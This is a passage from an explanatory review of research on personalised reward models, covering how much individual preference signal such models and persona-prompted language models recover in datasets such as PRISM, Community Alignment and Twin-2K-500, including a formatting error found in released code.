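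Shenfeld and colleagues shrink the weights towards zero by penalising large ones. Someone whose weights are all zero is indifferent between every pair of responses, so zero is a poor starting point if most people share some preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from the population instead and splits each person's weights into a population part and a personal deviation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts from the expectation that everyone gives each feature equal weight, then updates this with one person's comparisons.

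### When ignoring identity is better

Barreto and colleagues argue that whether a reward model should distinguish between people depends on how much they disagree. With unlimited data, a model that does so would never be less accurate than one that doesn't, but it has more to learn. If everyone has the same preferences, distinguishing between people can't improve the best achievable accuracy, and the model may need more data to reach it. If people disagree, a model that doesn't distinguish between them has limited accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

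With shrinkage, the analyst does not have to choose entirely between the population's answers and one person's. When p² is close to zero, the weight on a person's own answers is also close to zero, so personalising does little harm if the analyst has estimated p² well. The risk is in giving each person's own answers full weight when people mostly agree with each other.

Barreto and colleagues tested their argument on simulated users, who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model that ignored users' identities became more accurate as the users became more alike. The personalised model's accuracy hardly depended on how much users disagreed, as long as the model could learn at least 32 features.

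With ten comparisons from each new user, the personalised model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. The 2024 language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in a prompt. Another version, which learned its features from anonymous answers and personalised only the weights, was no more accurate than a model that ignored identity altogether.

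The researchers also used existing reward models in place of users. The personalised model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but this test favoured it because the researchers had kept only comparisons on which at least three simulated users disagreed with the majority.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested a similar model on both simulated and real people. Their simulated users, from a dataset called PersonalLLM, are mixtures of ten reward models. The real people either compared summaries of posts on the website Reddit, in a dataset called TL;DR, or took part in PRISM:

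| Users | Accuracy of one model for everyone | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated, moderately diverse | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Simulated, fairly similar | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| 40 people comparing summaries | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 1,286 people in PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The benefit fell from 7.4 percentage points to 2.8 as the simulated users became more alike, which supports Barreto and colleagues' argument. The benefit for people comparing summaries was also 2.8 points.

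The PRISM result is surprisingly good, given that the researchers had fewer than four comparisons per person on average. For people who took no part in the first stage of training, accuracy rose from 61% to 71%, while two other personalised methods scored below 60%. If the weights captured individual tastes, giving everyone the average weights should remove most of the gain.

### Eight methods on three datasets

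Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on the same three datasets. They began by measuring how much the users disagreed:

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 synthetic | 8 synthetic | 5 human |
| Comparisons with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Comparisons on which at least 30% of users opposed the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
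| How often each user agreed with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

The users in P-SOUPS are invented characters with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so their near-total disagreement is deliberate. The PersonalLLM users in this study are eight reward models. Only TL;DR contains human preferences, which come from the five people who had compared the most summaries.

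These measures count noise as disagreement. Five people with identical tastes could produce all the TL;DR figures. Suppose they always agreed on 42% of comparisons and, on the rest, each picked the less popular summary 32% of the time by chance. They would then disagree on 49% of comparisons, at least two of the five would oppose the others on 27%, and each person would agree with the majority about 85% of the time. Dong and colleagues list the consistency of the human users as unknown.

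The table below gives the accuracy of four of the methods with the most training data:

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One model, with the user's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| A shared model that learns a description of each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report differences between methods of up to 36 percentage points, such as the gap between 86% and 50% on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, the best method was only four points better than one model for everyone, and separate models for each person were two points worse than that shared model. So when people mostly agreed, using one model for everyone was better than learning about each person in isolation, but learning from everyone while allowing for differences was better still.

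The large gains all come from synthetic users, who never contradict themselves. Their σ² is zero, so the crossover point σ²/p² is also zero, and every answer reveals their true preference. Real people's answers would be less informative, even if their tastes differed just as much.

The average accuracy also hides a case of the Clemente problem. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single model for everyone predicted this user's preferences correctly 35% of the time, compared with 57% for the shared model and 71% for the user's own separate model. The shared model had the best average and was more accurate than separate models for six of the other seven users, but its predictions for this user, the most unusual of the eight, seem to have been too close to the others' preferences.

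For new PersonalLLM users, training the common model further on just 30 comparisons reduced its accuracy from 74% to 71%, probably because it fitted some chance patterns in the small sample. With the same 30 comparisons, a method trained on other users' answers to predict a person's preferences from a few examples reached 83%, close to the 85% of separate models trained on full data.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

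Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, which they call a "personalisation tax". They started with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a standard set of such tests, and trained it further on each dataset:

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, one model for everyone | 70% | 58% |
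| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM, one model for everyone | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, one model for everyone | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |

"Personalisation tax" is a misleading name for these losses, because on every dataset the model that ignored identity lost more than the separate models did. A developer who trained on the same data without personalisation would still have had the losses. The more likely cause is further training on data that did not reward safety or sound reasoning, and users who gave contradictory answers probably made the losses worse on P-SOUPS.

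## Testing whether the personal part predicts anything

A personalised model gives different people different predictions whether or not it has learned anything about them. If Aiko's fitted weights differ from Ben's, the cause could be their tastes or just chance variation in the answers they happened to give. A good test has four steps:

1. Hold out some of each person's answers and fit the model without them.
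2. Predict the held-out answers, and compare the accuracy with that of a population model fitted to the same data.
3. Swap the models, so that Ben's weights predict Aiko's answers. If they do as well as her own, the model has learned nothing specific to her.
4. Plant a known personal signal in the data and check that the method finds it. Without this step, a method that finds no personal tastes could simply be unable to find any.

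It is best to hold out whole conversations or prompts, as Raj did in one of his tests. Someone who rates four responses to one prompt produces six pairs, and if the training data include her preferences for A over B and B over C, the model can predict that she prefers A to C without having learned anything about her taste.

The swap and the comparison with the population can give different verdicts. Suppose p² is 0.3 and σ² is 1, and we want to predict how much Aiko likes tuna:

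| Prediction | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One answer from Aiko | σ² = 1.0 |
| One answer from Ben | 2p² + σ² = 1.6 |
| The population average | p² = 0.3 |
| Shrinkage, using Aiko's answer and the population average | p²σ²/(p² + σ²) = 0.23 |

Aiko's answer predicts her taste better than Ben's answer does, so it contains some personal information. But a model that relied on it alone would predict her taste much less accurately than the population average does. Swapping in another person's answer can therefore show whether there is a personal signal, but we also need to compare the model with the population average to see whether it uses that signal well enough to be useful.

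### How one prediction for everyone can score well

Many studies skip the population comparison and report only how close the predictions are to people's answers. Here are two people's ratings of three kinds of sushi, on a scale from 0 to 100, with two sets of predictions:

| | Tuna | Shrimp | Cucumber | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko's ratings | 90 | 45 | 15 | |
| Ben's ratings | 70 | 55 | 25 | |
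| Same prediction for both | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Personal prediction for Aiko | 75 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Personal prediction for Ben | 55 | 40 | 10 | 15 |

The personal predictions match every difference between Aiko's and Ben's ratings exactly, but they are all 15 points too low. The shared prediction uses no information about either person, yet its average error is less than half as large. It also correlates above 0.98 with each person's ratings, because both like tuna most and cucumber least.

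Subtracting each item's average rating from both the ratings and the predictions removes this advantage. The shared prediction then becomes zero for everyone, so it explains none of the differences between people, while the personal predictions correlate perfectly with those differences.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applied this test to language models that imitate survey respondents. Researchers give the model a description of a real person, called a persona, and ask it to answer as that person would. The paper reviewed 77 papers on this practice, and only six compared the model's predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six checked whether the average answer to each question would have predicted those answers more accurately.

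They made that comparison in four public datasets. The Megastudy and Twin-2K-500 drew on the same pool of participants, ANES is an American political survey, and SocSci210 is a collection of social science experiments. Accuracy is out of 100, but its definition varies, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variance in people's deviations that the model explained |
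|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer did better than the language model every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average comes from other participants' answers to the same question, which the model never saw. A researcher with a new question has no such average, so a model's estimate of it might still be useful. In the Megastudy, the models' average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with people's. But the models did poorly on individuals, shown in the last column, even when Ahn and colleagues corrected for the models' mistakes about the averages. In the Megastudy, the correction raised the figure only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

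The models made some use of the personas. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance. Like Aiko's single answer, they therefore passed the swap test but were less accurate than the population average.

### Is the rest noise?

A low score might only mean that people are inconsistent. Twin-2K-500 is useful here because participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues split the variance in people's deviations from the average answer in much the same way as the two-round sushi survey:

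| Part | Share of the variance | How much of it the language model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the person and the question | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| The person's general tendency to give high or low answers | 6.4% | about a third |
| Noise | 38.8% | |

In total, 61.2% of the variance was stable, so noise explains only a minority of what the model missed. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the part specific to the person and the question, close to the 59% limit for a single answer. That limit is p²/(p² + σ²), or 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), which leaves out a small change in people's general tendency between the two occasions.

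The personas may have lacked the right information, or the model may have failed to use it, and there is evidence for both. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered a personal signal that explained 13.4% of the variance. On 29 questions about other topics it recovered only 0.4%, although stable differences between people were about as large as on the policy questions. Personas probably contain more clues about someone's politics than about how they will respond to an experiment on decision-making.

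The researchers also fitted a simple regression to the records behind the personas. It explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much as the language model, so the records contained information that the model didn't use. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers which records mattered for each question, but it still explained only a quarter of the stable variance.

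In the Megastudy, richer personas raised the variance explained a little, from 0.1% with no persona to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on this. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Training the models on human answers made their predictions for individuals worse. In the Megastudy, it made the simulated group look more realistic by increasing the typical spread of the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the personal signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance.

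A similar problem appeared in SocSci210, where one trained model explained 7.6% of the variance in the studies it was trained on but only 0.7% in new ones. An untrained model explained 1.8% in the new studies.

### Removing the personal weights

Those language models had to infer people's answers from descriptions. A reward model with personal weights can learn from what people chose, so it should have a better chance of predicting their preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026) tests whether such weights help, using the earlier split into population weights and personal deviations.

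An existing reward model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the method combines into a few features. A penalty on large deviations shrinks them toward zero. Setting every deviation to zero removes the personal part and leaves a population model.

The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries compared chatbot responses. The test covered 200 selected participants, who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and the new method raised this by 3.0 percentage points. Removing the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between runs. All of the measurable improvement therefore came from the population weights.

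The result was the same at every penalty strength the researchers tried, including no penalty at all, so it probably wasn't caused by a penalty strong enough to suppress real differences between people. The result was also the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

The researchers then kept the features and population weights fixed and estimated deviations for 60 new people:

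| Comparisons from each new person | Population weights only | With personal deviations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

Personalising never helped. With five or ten comparisons it seems to have done some harm, probably by fitting noise, but these differences were only about as large as the variation between runs. For the new people, the population weights were 2.9 points more accurate than the existing reward model.

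The method also failed the swap test on real data. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, people's own weights predicted their choices no better than weights fitted to someone else.

### Planting a signal

To test whether the method could detect personal tastes, the researchers invented 60 people who liked some qualities of a response and disliked others, and had them all judge the same responses. Accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, with one set of weights for everybody, and 91% with each person's own weights. Using another person's weights instead reduced accuracy by about 40 points on average over four runs.

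The second check used real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers chose a direction in the space of 4,096 numbers and removed any difference between the two responses along it. They then added an artificial difference, with one sign for one group of people and the opposite sign for another. Each person had 15 comparisons:

| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy of the method | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
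|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 57% | 54% |
| Half the typical difference between two responses | 83% | 57% | 88% |

These checks rule out the simplest objections, that the method can't represent people with opposite tastes and that 15 comparisons are too few to detect a strong, consistent difference between them. If PRISM contained two camps as sharply divided as the planted ones, the method should have found them.

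However, the planted preferences were much easier to find than real ones would be. They were perfectly consistent, and in the PRISM check each person belonged to one of only two groups. Both checks also defined people's preferences using the same 4,096 numbers as the method. Those numbers come from a reward model built to score responses the same way for every user, so they may leave out details that matter to only some people. If so, planting preferences in those numbers could not reveal what is missing.

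### An error in earlier results

*Reward Basis Decomposition* also casts doubt on the 71% accuracy that Bose and colleagues reported for their method, LoRe, on PRISM.

The code released with LoRe stored the response a person chose as ordinary text, but stored the rejected responses as a list. When the program converted both to text, the rejected responses gained extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out data had the same fault, so testing on it did not expose the problem.

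The released code gave about 98% accuracy on held-out answers. After correcting the format, the researchers got about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the formatting error affected the published figures. The 71% figure therefore should not count as evidence that a few answers reveal someone's taste.

Swapping users' weights could have exposed the problem. Because the stray punctuation was the same for everybody, Ben's weights would have identified Aiko's chosen responses about as well as her own did. That would have shown that the high accuracy had little to do with personal taste.

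### A small signal in a narrower model

A more limited model did find personal preferences in Community Alignment. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for features of responses on which people disagreed. The most divisive by far was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The researchers fitted a population model to the half of participants who had given the fewest answers. For each of the remaining participants, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, starting from the population's value. With 16 conversations per person, this raised the AUC for predicting held-out choices by up to 1.1%. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Choosing conversations in which the responses differed most in format improved predictions more, with fewer answers.

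This gain is small but statistically significant. It suggests that the dataset contains some personal signal, and that a model with one weight to learn can detect it even when a model with several cannot. But the population model came from people who gave few answers, and those who gave many could have different tastes as a group. Some of the gain might therefore come from correcting the weight for the whole group rather than for each person. Swapping the learned weights between participants would show how much of the gain is personal.

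### Asking the same people two years later

Testing a model on held-out answers shows how well it predicts preferences, but not whether people like a personalised chatbot's responses. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people this directly in *PRISM-X*.

The original PRISM study took place in 2023. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, rated responses from up to four chatbots, and continued each conversation with the one they had rated highest. They also described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

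- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model with further training on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together
- the same model with further training that also learned a short code for each participant, consisting of ten artificial words that the program adds to the prompt
- a model that received a written description of the participant in its instructions

Each participant talked to all four about four subjects, including something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They chose a favourite after the first response, then rated the full conversations from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription:

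| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with the generic model | Price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both kinds of training clearly helped, but pooled training achieved three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The difference between personalised and pooled training, 1.46 points on the 100-point scale, was statistically significant. The differences in first choices and prices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the personalised and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

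Length explains some of these results. Participants tended to choose longer responses, and the trained models wrote more than the generic one. The model with the written description wrote least, which accounts for much of its poor performance. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with personalised training still did better than the generic one on all their main measures, while the advantage of pooled training shrank more. They also note that they used small models and did not optimise the descriptions, so the poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence of how such descriptions would perform in the best chatbots.

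The 1.46-point difference may not measure the value of knowing the person, because the two trained models had different training objectives and the personalised one might have been slightly better for everybody. Testing a fifth model that used another participant's code would have distinguished between these two explanations.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to role-play each participant. When shown the participants' actual conversations, it closely reproduced the four models' overall popularity, with a correlation of 0.99, though it swapped the top two. But its average Kendall correlation with an individual's ranking was only 0.22. For comparison, the correlation between participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations was 0.57.

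When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, it picked the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time. The reported odds imply that about a third of participants ranked the personalised model first, so always guessing that model would have worked just as well. The simulated participants could estimate a population ranking but were almost useless for predicting an individual's preferences.

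### Why the personal gains are so small

The success of pooled training is only weak evidence that people want much the same things from a chatbot, because the improvement also depends on how poor the original model was. Pooled training could greatly improve a bad model even if people's tastes differed widely, so the size of the personal component has to be measured separately.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated how much weight each of 1,396 people in PRISM gave to features such as length. They separated differences between people that persisted across conversations from those that changed from one conversation to the next. People differed consistently in how much they valued several features, most of all length, so shared taste is not the whole explanation.

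Any one person's weights were hard to estimate because the median participant had only six conversations. The best personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11. A developer with similar data would gain far more by improving the pooled model first.

Noise and a shortage of data make each other worse. Suppose half of people slightly prefer formal responses and the other half slightly prefer informal ones, and that each person picks her preferred style 55% of the time. A model that goes by the majority of a person's past choices would do as follows:

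| Past choices | Chance of identifying her preference | Accuracy on her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 65% | 51.5% |
| 225 | 93% | 54.3% |

Even perfect knowledge of her preference would give an accuracy of only 55%. If she picked her preferred style 95% of the time, 15 choices would almost always reveal it. The signals planted in PRISM were similarly easy to detect, so the test cannot rule out that people's real preferences were too weak to detect from so few answers.

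A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment. Its 225 comparisons per person would usually be enough to detect a single weak preference, yet the full method showed no benefit. But real people may have many weak preferences about different features, and estimating all of them takes more data than estimating one. The narrower model's success with paragraphs and lists fits this explanation.

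Most of the variation in Twin-2K-500 was stable, so noise alone is not a good explanation for why language models fail to imitate survey respondents. That result does not carry over directly to judgements of chatbot responses, because people may have firmer views on economic policy than on which of two similar paragraphs is better.

Another explanation is that people in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a pooled model can learn something about them without knowing who they are. Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones. If everybody asked the same questions, a pooled model would be right about half of the users, and a perfect personalised model would be right about all of them. But suppose 80% of questions about programming come from people who want short answers, and 80% of questions about relationships come from people who want long ones. A pooled model could then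 predict the preferred length from the subject and be right 80% of the time, so personalisation could add at most 20 percentage points instead of 50.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could have narrowed the gap in their experiment. If participants returned to the same subjects in the same style as two years earlier, the model with pooled training would already have been partly personalised. The planted-signal checks do not rule this out, because the 60 invented people all judged the same responses and a model could not tell them apart by their prompts.

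A new study could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same prompts and responses. Repeating some of them a few weeks later would measure how much of each person's taste is stable. If much of it is, but a person's own weights still predict their choices no better than someone else's, the problem is the model or the amount of data. Collecting more answers from a few participants would then show which. Participants could also write some of their own prompts, to test whether prompts reveal people's tastes. If personalisation helps more with the shared prompts than with the participants' own, the pooled model has probably been learning their tastes from what they ask.
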